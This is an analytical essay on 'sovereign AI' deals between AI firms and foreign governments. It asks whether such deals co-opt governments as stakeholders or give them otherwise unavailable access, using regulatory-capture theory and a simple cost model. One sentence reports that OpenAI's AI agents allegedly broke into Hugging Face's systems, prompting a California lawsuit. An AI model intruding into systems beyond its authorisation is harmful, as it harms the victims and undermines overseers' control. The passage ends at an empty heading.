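# Sovereign AI partnerships and the independence of foreign governments from AI firms

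## What governments and AI firms agree to in these deals

Since 2025 the leading AI firms, OpenAI most of all, have signed agreements with governments outside their home countries. Under some of these, a firm helps build data centres in the partner country. Under others, it supplies AI models to ministries or chatbots to schools, and in a few cases the state invests in the firm or its projects. Both sides usually call the result "sovereign AI". The agreements have drawn attention because a government, unlike most customers, can regulate the firm, fine it, or refuse it land and electricity. People disagree about whether signing an agreement makes a government less free to do so.

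### Sovereign AI and the AI stack

Sovereign AI broadly means a country's control over the AI it relies on, but definitions differ. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites two. The World Economic Forum defines it as reducing reliance on foreign technology by building up domestic capabilities, while IBM defines it as the capacity of a nation or organisation to control the AI technology it uses. A government using foreign products could therefore meet IBM's definition, if it had enough control over them, without meeting the Forum's.

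Academic writers tend to divide sovereign AI into parts. *Sovereign AI* (2025) lists data, computing power, models, and norms (the rules and safety standards that apply). *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes control over each part as ranging from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. It also uses Stanford researchers' distinction between data sovereignty, which concerns whose law governs personal and government data, and cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who can access it. Much of what firms sell as sovereign AI is closer to data or cloud sovereignty than to control over the AI itself.

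The AI stack is the set of layers that an AI service needs: energy, data centres, chips, cloud software, models, and applications. Hardly any country owns all of them. Singapore has developed its own language models for Southeast Asia but makes no cutting-edge AI chips. India has models for Indian languages, but they run largely on American chips and cloud services. CSET calls this "partial sovereignty" and argues that policymakers should ask which layers a country controls instead of whether it is sovereign.

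Training and inference make very different demands on the stack. To train a model, a developer runs a vast body of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips, usually for months. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request takes little computing power, but the work continues for as long as people use the service. The chips that a deal puts in a partner country are often meant for inference.

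Few countries can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at a given time. CSET estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. A country would also need researchers and capital on the same scale. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that most governments need to adapt the best available AI because building a model from scratch is out of reach. OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments believing this, but the figures on computing power are consistent with this view.

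Governments can also use open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without the developer's help or permission. But by CSET's count, nine of the ten best open models are Chinese. A government that wants the strongest one will usually end up with Chinese technology instead of American, even if nobody can later take the copy away.

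### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched its programme for governments on 7 May 2025 as an offshoot of Stargate, the data-centre project it had announced that January with President Trump and its partners Oracle and SoftBank. In the launch text, *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) said that many countries had asked for their own Stargates. It offered to help build data centres in partner countries and to provide citizens with a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. It also said it would keep strengthening the security of its models and help raise a national start-up fund that combined local money with its own. OpenAI promised to coordinate all this with the American government, and presented it as a democratic alternative to AI that authoritarian states would use to consolidate power. It planned ten projects for the first phase.

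As part of the offer, OpenAI asked partner countries to invest in "expanding the global Stargate Project", which it described as an investment in continued American leadership. Ten days later, in a short paper on security, OpenAI stated more explicitly that the programme included commitments from partner nations to invest in Stargate "here in the U.S.", and that one of the programme's guiding principles was to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"* described the plan as selling technology to countries and turning them into investors, which seems fair.

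The security paper also covers who controls the models. Nobody can access them, or OpenAI's information systems, without the firm's direct approval. The firm assesses the risks of each new model before deploying it, and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. A partner can therefore have the building, power line and chips on its own territory without controlling the model that runs on them or being assured of getting the next one.

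A localised version of ChatGPT can follow a national curriculum, as a pilot for Estonian students does, and can leave out content that local law forbids, as long as it tells the user what kind of material is missing and why. But every version remains subject to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. OpenAI prohibits uses such as mass surveillance in every country and does not let localisation alter "the substance or balance of facts". Citizens of a repressive partner state might welcome these rules, but a foreign company wrote them and can change them.

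The programme grew quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) reported. By then the firm counted more than 50 countries it had had some contact with, according to GMX's *Ex-chancellor George Osbourne joins OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) lists only eleven actual partnerships, in countries with a combined population of more than 350 million.

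Those eleven partnerships share a label but differ in content, so a country's place on the list is little guide to what its government has agreed to. Six involve new data centres: Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. The German partnership is about AI tools for government agencies, the Estonian and Greek ones mainly about schools, and the Irish and Italian ones about small businesses and start-ups. The other party is not always a government. In Argentina, a private company, Sur Energy, leads the proposed project. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) presents the project as following talks with President Milei and his cabinet.

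The programme changed direction in January 2026, when *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) announced new offers in education, health, skills training, cybersecurity, disaster response and support for start-ups. The "capability overhang" is the gap between what AI tools can do and what people use them for. OpenAI measured it by how much reasoning its models did for different users, and found that a heavy user drew on about seven times as much as a typical user paying for the same plan. Osborne warned that countries that make less use of AI's capabilities might fall behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse".

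In its new list of offers, the firm asks governments to use its product in schools, clinics and offices, but does not ask them to invest in Stargate. Using the product is much cheaper for a government than co-financing a data centre, and it brings the firm closer to the daily work of the state. Singapore, Malta and Chile have since joined.

### Comparable offers from other firms

The market for sovereign AI existed before OpenAI entered it. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) dates the idea's worldwide spread to early 2024, when the chip maker Nvidia launched its AI sovereignty initiatives, and regards Nvidia as a main driver and beneficiary of the term. Nvidia benefits because it can sell chips to nearly every country that wants to depend less on others. In 2025 it agreed to equip a 500-megawatt data centre for Humain, a Saudi state-owned company.

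Microsoft works with the Emirati firm Core42 on a sovereign cloud for the UAE, which wants a fully "AI-native" government by 2027. Google Cloud runs a national programme in Singapore to speed up companies' adoption of AI. Amazon supplies some of the cloud computing that India's AI sector uses, and sells European customers a separate "sovereign cloud" from data centres in Germany. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025 on the use of AI in public services. Among Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI markets what it calls sovereign infrastructure, which combines Chinese models with hardware on the buyer's premises, but CSET points out that the buyer still depends on Chinese technology.

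*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares AI with the struggle of states to control their own oil, and calls this line of business "sovereignty-as-a-service". The phrase is somewhat critical, because a provider can withdraw a service. But a government with no domestic supplier may reasonably prefer a service with conditions to none.

### Four types of deal

The agreements fall roughly into four types, which differ in what the government contributes and how hard they would be to undo.

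The most physical part of these deals is a data-centre campus. In Australia, NEXTDC is to develop an A$7 billion campus in Sydney with a large cluster of AI chips, so that OpenAI's most advanced models can run inside the country for sensitive government and research work. The host country typically contributes land, permits and a share of its electricity, sometimes a very large share. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents as the programme's first partnership, is to reach one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

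In a second type of deal, firms supply models to public bodies. Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI on 2 November 2026, one of them for a project that converts government rules into a form that AI systems can read. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system that helps officials check applications for permits and certificates, and links each assessment to the rule behind it. Officials keep the final decision. A pilot is already running on food imports, and inference runs in data centres inside the UAE. In a deal like this, a government rearranges its own procedures around a supplier's product, and its staff learn to work that way. How much of that work would carry over to a different supplier depends on technical details that the announcement leaves out.

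Some deals provide licences for citizens or schools. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens a paid version of ChatGPT free of charge, but most such licences come under Education for Countries, the largest part of the January 2026 extension. At its launch OpenAI (2026) named eight partners: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and the Italian association of university rectors. They get a version of ChatGPT for education, training and certificates for teachers and students, and joint research on how the tools affect learning. The rollout generally starts with teachers. University students already have access, and secondary-school pupils begin with small pilots.

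Estonia has gone furthest, with ChatGPT Edu reaching more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers there in its first year. In a May 2026 update, OpenAI (2026) reported over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, which probably covers schools alone. The University of Tartu and Stanford are working with the firm to study the effects on about 20,000 Estonian students. The May update also added Singapore to the list of partners.

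Elsewhere, many people can use a tool without using it much. In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators completed training, and the 44,000 active users among them sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, which is about 34 each, or roughly one a day. A school system could give up that level of use without much difficulty. It would be harder if the system came to rely on the same tool for lesson plans, marking and pupils' records. The Estonian pilot, which incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods, is a step in that direction.

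The fourth type, state investment in the firm, reverses the flow of money. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that Gulf funds were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. Besides wanting a good product at a low price, as a government that buys licences does, a government that owns shares wants the firm to prosper, and it might lose money if new legal limits were placed on the firm.

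One country can combine several types of deal. The UAE hosts a campus, uses the models in its administration, takes part in the education programme and has agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States. Chile is at the other end of the range.

### The memorandum with Chile

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced a memorandum of understanding with Chile's science ministry. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent that usually creates no legal duty to buy, build or invest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, calls this agreement a non-binding pact and quotes OpenAI's statement that it "sets no investment or purchasing commitment".

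The fullest account of OpenAI's agreement with Chile's science ministry is GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), an article by the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio, which had seen the document. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the three-page agreement. It aims to improve public services, train civil servants, explore support for the ministry's own technology and help Chilean start-ups. The two sides will look into using ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex, and products for education, health and cybersecurity. OpenAI's representatives will join monthly working meetings with the ministry. The agreement sets no minimum purchase and promises no infrastructure in Chile, and any services will need a separate contract.

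Lincolao described Chile as the first Latin American country to sign under the programme. OpenAI's January list already included Argentina, so the minister may have been counting only agreements signed by governments.

Most of the argument in Chile has been about what the memorandum leaves open. It does not authorise OpenAI to use state databases, but it leaves the terms for handling data to "future contracts". In Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), the researcher Claudia López warns that those contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one supplier. The memorandum also leaves the price open. According to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026), the first stage is free, and public bodies will pay if they go on to develop their own projects. Chile remains free to choose another supplier at that point, but rival bidders will be at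 a disadvantage because public staff will have trained on OpenAI's tools.

Reactions were divided. Eduardo Cretton, a member of parliament, congratulated the minister on bringing in AI to make the state more efficient, and mocked critics for preferring a state that runs like a pedal-powered tank. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company with so little ethics. *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), an opinion column in El Mostrador, makes a more careful criticism. It does not object to the use of OpenAI's tools as such, but warns that the hurry to modernise could give a corporation outsized influence over priorities that public decisions ought to set.

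Singapore's memorandum with OpenAI contains more than this. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced a commitment by the firm of more than S$300 million, centred on a new applied AI laboratory. A government can therefore expect substantial benefits from a non-binding agreement, and may be sorry to lose them.

### What a foreign government could do to restrain a firm

The day before OpenAI announced the Chilean memorandum, prosecutors in California sued the firm over alleged safety failings in its models. The suit followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California could sue because OpenAI is based there. Authorities in a firm's home country, here the United States, have legal power over its offices, staff and exports.

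A foreign government has less power over an AI firm than the firm's home government does, but it can still constrain the firm. It can pass laws that bind any firm selling in its market, as the European Union has done with its AI Act. It can stop buying from the firm or set conditions, such as requiring outside experts to test a model before a ministry uses it. If the firm wants to build a campus, the government can withhold the site, the grid connection or the finance. It can also join other states in supporting international limits. A government that is able and willing to use these powers can check the firm, but its influence depends on how much the firm needs what the country has, and most countries are small customers.

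A deal might affect a government's ability to act against its supplier. If permit offices and schools come to depend on one supplier, a ministry that wants to punish it must first work out how to keep them open. The money, time and lost service of replacing the supplier (the switching cost) also give the ministry a reason to tolerate more from it. But a deal can also give a government more ways to put pressure on a firm. Before signing, Chile had no monthly meeting at which to press OpenAI and no contract to withhold. A country with a large campus on its territory controls the land and perhaps the electricity.

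A deal might also affect a government's willingness to act against the firm. The partner government gains a stake in the firm's success, which may be shares, a co-financed building, expected revenue, or just political credit for the minister who attended the signing. A state that hosts a firm's data centres and owns part of the firm may have more power over it than almost any other foreign government, but less reason to use that power.

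## The case that the deals turn possible opponents into stakeholders

On the co-optation view, signing one of these deals reduces a government's willingness to restrain the firm more than it increases the government's power over it. The firm does not need to bribe or threaten anyone. If the government does well when the firm does well, a minister considering a new restriction will find that it would also harm the minister's own schools, budget and reputation.

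### Co-optation and regulatory capture

The idea of co-optation owes much to *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the American sociologist Philip Selznick. The book is a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to dam the Tennessee River and develop the surrounding region. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the book's definition: an organisation co-opts when it absorbs newcomers into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". The authority needed the goodwill of the local farm establishment, so it ran much of its agricultural programme through the state agricultural colleges and their advisers. It won their support, but they also pulled its policies towards the interests of better-off farmers.

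The Tennessee case matches the AI deals only partly. There, a public agency absorbed outside interests, whereas here a private firm would be absorbing governments, mostly by offering them shares, buildings and services instead of a place in its leadership. Still, some evidence suggests that opponents become quieter when they have something to lose. *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, a doctoral dissertation from Emory University, reports that opposition parties under dictatorships mobilise less when the regime co-opts them with political appointments. Such an appointment is very different from a ChatGPT licence for Estonian schools, so the finding supports the general mechanism but is little guide to its strength here.

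The other source is the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries come to control the bodies that regulate them. Most writers trace it to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. One example is the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries and where rail journeys were long, which meant that lorries competed less with trains. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could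 therefore take the railway's business.

Stigler argued that democracies allow this because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large one whose members each lose a little, an idea ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. AI firms are a very small group, while the many people who would benefit from restraining them are mostly not paying attention.

Later critics accept that capture happens but think that scholars diagnose it too readily. A favourite exhibit is a letter of 1892 in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because it would grow sympathetic to the railways and shield them from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted. To claim capture, in their view, a writer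 has to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that perhaps no case meets that standard without controversy, and that Carpenter and Moss partly concede this in a footnote. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them.

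The co-optation view of AI deals requires fewer assumptions in one respect, since a government can go easy on a firm without the firm having planned it. But the view is harder to test because it mainly predicts that a government will do nothing, which can happen for many other reasons, including lack of staff, lack of interest and a sincere belief that a new rule would be bad.

### How a deal could change a government's choices

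A government that signs an agreement with an AI firm may gain reasons not to restrict that firm later. If the state has bought shares or co-financed a campus, a rule that cuts the firm's revenue also cuts the state's, and a half-built data centre is worth much less without its main tenant. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, warn that residents could end up bearing part of a company's running costs, and that talk of sovereignty helps to justify this. A minister who has told voters that the project is worth higher electricity bills will not want it to fail.

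Public services may also have come to rely on the firm. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* describes a hypothetical Latin American government that buys cameras, facial recognition and predictive policing software on generous credit from a foreign consortium. When citizens ask about false positives and discrimination, officials learn that the code is a trade secret. They also learn that challenging the system would put the financing, technical support and future updates at risk, even though the supplier never makes a threat.

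Reliance on a vendor can also keep a government from discovering problems it would object to. Turobov (2025) argues in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* that officials cannot assess the accuracy or bias of a system in a hospital or welfare office without access to the model, its training data and the logic of its decisions. If that access requires the vendor's consent, the government cannot audit the system without it. Britain has a public institute that tests frontier models for risks, but Turobov is concerned with the hundreds of ordinary systems already in use.

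Officials could also gain a personal stake through the prospect of later jobs at the firms. Carpenter and Moss recall a member of the American telecommunications regulator who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a senior job at a regulated company. They treat the case as only a plausible sign of capture. The AI equivalent is weaker. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for countries, had left the British finance ministry nine years before joining, so it makes little sense to read his job as a reward for favours in office. At most, his appointment shows serving ministers that such jobs exist.

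Political credit probably matters more than future employment. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* cites research suggesting that governments use the phrase "sovereign AI" to signal their commitment to technological development. A minister who has stood beside a firm's chief executive to announce a national partnership would find it awkward to say later that the firm's latest model is unsafe.

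Some firms also help write the policy. ICTworks, a blog on technology in international development, notes that Nigeria's AI strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as stakeholders in its formulation. Kenya's policy says that relying on funding and support from international organisations and private companies may limit the autonomy of local AI projects. Officials have good reason to consult these firms, which know far more about the technology than most ministries do. But even if everyone involved is honest, a strategy drafted with suppliers' help is likely to treat buying more AI as the obvious goal and leave awkward questions for later.

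Governments without a deal can also have a reason to stay on good terms with AI firms, since the firms are offering fewer campuses than there are governments that might want one. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of national output in 2024. They argue that AI firms could use this kind of dependence to deter strict oversight by threatening to move elsewhere.

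### A simple model of the decision

These pressures fit into one inequality. A government acts against the firm if

**p × B > S + D + H**

Here B is what the country would gain from restraining the firm, and p is the chance that this government's action succeeds. S is what the government would lose on its stake, which includes shares, buildings, expected revenue and political credit. D is the harm from losing service and switching to another supplier. H is the harm from retaliation by the firm's home state, such as tariffs or restrictions on chip exports.

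Suppose a country wants the firm to withdraw a model until outside experts have tested it. Success would be worth $1 billion to the country, and the government puts the chance of success at 30%, so the expected gain is $300 million. Before any deal, the country has no stake in the firm. If it pressed its demand, a few ministries would have to replace some software, and the government fears a modest trade reprisal. The country then signs a deal that includes a small investment and a chatbot for schools.

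| Invented figures, $ million | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (p × B) | 300 | 300 |
| Loss on stake (S) | 0 | 70 |
| Lost service and switching (D) | 40 | 130 |
| Retaliation by home state (H) | 150 | 150 |
| Total cost | 190 | 350 |
| Decision | Acts | Holds back |

The deal adds $160 million to the cost of acting, less than a sixth of what success would be worth. That raises the chance of success the government needs to justify acting from 19% to 35%, which is enough to reverse its decision. The firm's conduct hasn't changed, and nobody in the government has behaved badly.

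D partly measures how useful the service is. Losing a chatbot that saves teachers five hours a week would do far more harm than losing one they ignore. So a deal can be good for the country and still make its government more reluctant to act, and this effect grows as the product improves.

The inequality represents the government as one person, which probably understates the problem. The gain from restraint is spread over the whole population. Much of that gain lies in the future, and it may consist of accidents that never happen. The losses fall on a particular ministry, fund or minister, often within the year. If they make the decision, they may give S and D more weight than the public would, much as the railways cared more about lorry weights than the average Texan did.

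Other simplifications may overstate the case for co-optation. The table treats the costs as certain, but a firm that values the contract may give way before any school loses its chatbot, in which case most of D would never arise. The table also holds p fixed, but a government that hosts a campus may have a better chance of getting its way. If the deal raised p from 30% to 40%, the government would act.

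### Why governments might not act together

A single government often has little chance of changing a large firm's behaviour. Acting with others would improve the odds, but countries that do nothing would share much of the benefit. If a few countries force a firm to test its models before release, it will probably sell the tested models everywhere, which would make people in other countries safer too.

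Suppose ten governments all face the figures in the right-hand column. Any one of them acting alone would expect to lose $50 million. If all ten acted, the chance of success might rise to 80%, and each would expect to gain $450 million. But if nine had already committed, they might have a 75% chance without the tenth. Joining would add five percentage points, worth $50 million to the tenth government, and would cost it $350 million, so it does better to stay out and benefit from what the others do. Every government can reason this way, so none acts, and each forgoes the $450 million. A firm can make staying out even more attractive by offering the next campus to a country that did not join.

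Acting as a group does give countries some protection. Washington would find it harder to punish ten countries than one, and a firm could hardly cut them all off. In the example, though, the cost to each member would have to fall below $50 million before the tenth joined willingly. A binding arrangement avoids this problem by removing the choice. Members of the European Union cannot opt out of the AI Act to attract a data centre, although they can press for a weaker law.

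Turobov proposes something looser, an alliance in which Britain and other "middle powers" would recognise one another's safety assessments, set common standards and bargain jointly with the large firms. Turobov suggests Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as the other members. Four of these six countries (Britain, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) already have partnerships with OpenAI. The six could still act together, but most of them would be bargaining with a firm whose success they have some interest in.

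### Who makes the argument, and whether they allege intent

Few published critics set out the whole argument. Most describe how the deals create dependence and leave readers to infer that a dependent government will be lenient. They also disagree, sometimes unknowingly, about whether firms are doing this on purpose.

Yew and colleagues come closest to saying that the deals turn possible opponents into stakeholders. They compare sovereign AI, which they call "sovereignty as a service", with nineteenth-century schemes in which companies from the imperial powers built and ran railways, ports and telegraph lines abroad. They argue that when a government only subscribes to software, the supplier can switch it off if the government does not do what the supplier wants. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, which draws its parallel from oil, makes the milder claim that governments use Nvidia's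 story about national AI for their own ends, and that the same story can influence them to open up land and energy. An article in Tech Policy Press on OpenAI's promotion of "democratic AI" likewise presents help with local data centres as a bet that the centres will "lock in international relationships".

However, locking in customers is a common business aim, and a firm that wanted only to sell more would make much the same offers. Lobbying provides better evidence than the deals do of a wish to weaken regulation. Another Tech Policy Press article accuses OpenAI of regulatory capture, citing industry pressure on European rules and Sam Altman's public warning that the firm might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Altman said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The warning was still an open attempt to influence a law, which is the kind of action Carpenter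 and Moss require as evidence, but it did not depend on a sovereign AI deal.

Other writers describe an effect that does not require a plot. ICTworks calls the promotion of sovereign AI "a sales channel" and expressly denies that it is a conspiracy. Air Street Press' *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding. The reality is closer to digital colonialism* argues that pursuing independence makes countries more dependent. It gives the example of the UAE's $20 billion Stargate project, which runs on American chips and software. The publisher invests in AI companies, so this criticism does not come only from people who dislike the industry. The Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*, an opinion article by the Stanford fellow Marietje Schaake, also expects partners to become "structurally dependent", though more on the United States than on OpenAI. In the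 model, that worry is about H, and a government could have it without caring about OpenAI's profits.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a handful of corporations could control the AI systems people need to take part in society, and that the resulting concentration of power will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established". The paper does not discuss these deals, but if it is right, a delay caused by today's stakes could become permanent. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is more optimistic about what AI can do for poorer countries, but it also advises them to avoid deeper dependence on any single supplier. Its chapter *AI's Political Impact* cautions against generous incentives for AI investment and close ties between governments and AI firms.

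Singh and Reuel admit that it is unclear whether AI companies undermine state power deliberately or by accident. This may not matter much when a government is deciding whether to sign a deal, because it loses just as much by restricting its supplier whether or not the firm planned it. Intent matters more after the deal is signed. A government can counter an accidental effect with better contract terms, but a firm that wants the effect will look for a way around them.

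### Trade and strict customers

One objection is that all trade gives buyers a stake in their suppliers. A country that buys foreign aircraft, gas or medicines would also suffer if it fell out with the supplier, and hardly anyone thinks it should stop buying them. I think this objection is correct but incomplete.

A government's stake in an AI firm matters more when it is large and the government has few alternatives to the firm. Chile's memorandum includes no investment and no duty to buy, so it adds almost nothing to the government's stake or dependence, and the co-optation view gives little reason to worry about it yet. The case is stronger where one firm supplies schools, permit offices and a campus at once, few rivals offer anything as good, and the state also owns shares. Ordinary suppliers seldom meet all of these conditions, and they seldom sit in on the drafting of the policy that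 governs them.

A second objection is that a customer can also be a strict regulator. Public health services buy large quantities of medicine from companies whose products the state tests, restricts and sometimes bans. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, examined agencies including the American medicines regulator and found that capture was far from complete in each case. Buying can even help a government regulate, because it can write testing and access requirements into the contract. Many useful restrictions, such as a fine or a duty to report accidents, do not require a government to stop using the product, so D stays low.

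Often this is possible because different people do the buying and the regulating. An independent regulator's budget does not shrink when a supplier's shares fall, and the regulator does not have to find schools a replacement chatbot. Europe has some of this separation. The Greek and Estonian governments signed the education deals with OpenAI, but the European Commission supervises the firm's general-purpose models under the AI Act. The protection is weaker where the same leadership controls both the state's investments and its regulators, as in Abu Dhabi.

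## The case that the deals give countries access they would otherwise lack

People who defend the deals argue that a country loses more freedom by going without the best AI models than by depending on a foreign supplier for them. They compare a government that has signed a deal with one whose schools, ministries and companies have to use worse AI, whereas the co-optation view compares it with one that has stayed independent of AI firms.

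### The firms' argument and Washington's

OpenAI is probably right that most countries will have to adapt someone else's model. Its warning that the alternative is an authoritarian supplier is too simple, because Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also sell models, and a ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers without sending data to Beijing. But Mistral's and Cohere's models are less capable than the best ones, so a country that insists on the best has to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

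The American government wants these sales for its own reasons, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to promote exports of the whole AI stack, from chips to applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) says the program is meant to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. It favours proposals for markets where a buyer is still choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Selling the layers together should make American AI easier to buy, and presumably leaves fewer gaps for a Chinese supplier to fill.

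The argument for these deals is about American interests, but importing countries can benefit too. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement of 23 November under which Washington will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Qatar could not lawfully import these chips without American permission. Its national AI company, QAI, may receive up to 100,000 of them, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. As much as two thirds of the new capacity will therefore be in Qatar but outside Qatari control, and American rules on security and on who may use the chips will apply to all of it.

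### Why the UAE chose the American side

Some partner governments made this trade deliberately. The UAE had good relations with both the United States and China, and for several years its companies bought from both. In 2023 G42, the country's main AI company, began to phase out Chinese hardware so that it could keep working with American suppliers. In May 2025 the American government announced a major deal on chip exports to the UAE. Leicht writes in *Datacenter Delusions* that under this deal G42 would buy and run a large number of Nvidia's best chips.

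The UAE has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI and chips. An opinion article in Intelligent CIO Middle East, a trade magazine, defends the decision by arguing that no nation can secure the entire AI supply chain alone, and describes the UAE as "simply playing the game as it exists". It also raises the concern that access to Western technology could make the region less eager to develop its own.

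Emirati leaders had an alternative in Chinese equipment and gave it up for something they wanted more, which weakens the claim that firms tricked governments into these deals. They also lost some bargaining power, because a buyer that has removed its Chinese equipment cannot credibly threaten to return to it at short notice.

### The gains from using AI well

For partner countries that lack the UAE's money, the case for the deals rests mostly on adoption. In *The Race Worth Winning*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers (roughly, sizeable economies other than the United States and China) can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Anton Leicht studies the political economy of AI at Carnegie, and Dean Ball has advised the Trump White House on AI policy. If they are right, a country without a frontier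 developer should focus on using the technology better than its rivals do, much as a country can have excellent airlines without building aircraft.

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that countries need the best AI, rather than AI that is good enough, because small differences in capability may decide who wins. Companies with inferior models could lose business to foreign rivals. Government offices could receive more filings and legal challenges written by other people's AI than they can handle. Attackers with stolen or jailbroken models could overwhelm a country that defends itself with weaker ones. Leicht cites high-frequency trading, in which firms spend heavily to save microseconds, as a market where tiny advantages already matter.

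The security argument seems the strongest of these. Most public services do not resemble high-frequency trading, and a permit office could probably manage with last year's model. Leicht admits that the need for frontier AI is uncertain and claims only decent odds that at least some uses will require it. Those odds justify seeking access, but not accepting whatever terms are offered.

Leicht is also wary of national champions such as Mistral. These companies can follow the frontier at lower cost, but a government that has invested in one may keep waiting for it to catch up, or force public bodies to use it. Leicht claims that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of each meeting trying to log into a domestic video service, then switch to a phone call.

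Ordinary subscriptions do not solve the problem either, because young companies keep changing their prices and products, and a single customer has little say. Leicht therefore wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the major developers that would supply the state directly and set guarantees for the country's private companies. OpenAI's country partnerships are an early version, but Leicht finds most of the data-centre deals limited in scope and not designed to supply a whole economy. Leicht favours such deals, yet makes a stronger case for importing frontier AI than for the agreements governments have actually signed.

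### Trading computing power for access

Leicht's proposal for a better agreement, discussed in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, is to swap computing power for access. The partner country builds data centres quickly and offers them to American AI companies for inference. It provides things such as land, permits and grid connections faster than many places in the United States can. In return it asks for parity of commercial access, meaning that any model the companies sell in the United States must also be on sale in the partner country.

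Leicht advises governments to sign with the companies rather than with Washington, since a technology treaty can fall apart over an unrelated dispute about trade or defence. The company's own interest is supposed to protect the agreement. A company that serves many of its customers from a data centre in Norway, for example, would lose a lot if it fell out with the Norwegian government. If the American government then tried to block foreign access to the company's models, the company would lobby to exempt its partners.

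The guarantee has limits even if the company honours it. The company cannot lawfully sell what its home state forbids, so if Washington blocks a sale, it can only use its connections to lobby on the partner country's behalf. The promise of parity also does not set the price, and it covers only models that are on sale, while the leading developers have stronger ones that they use internally and have not released.

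The UAE can offer more computing capacity than almost any other partner, but it may still be in a poor position to demand a guarantee of access that would hold even if Washington opposed it. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht asks whether the UAE could become an "AI oil state". An oil state owns its oil, but the UAE has to import its chips, under American licences that most European countries don't need. It also negotiated its access with the American government, the counterpart Leicht would rather avoid.

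Compute-for-access does not require the state to own part of the firm. Leicht, one of the best-known advocates of importing American AI, opposes government shareholdings in AI companies as a way to pay for the disruption AI causes, partly because they give governments a perverse incentive not to regulate. Leicht agrees with the co-optation view on this point.

### The price of independence

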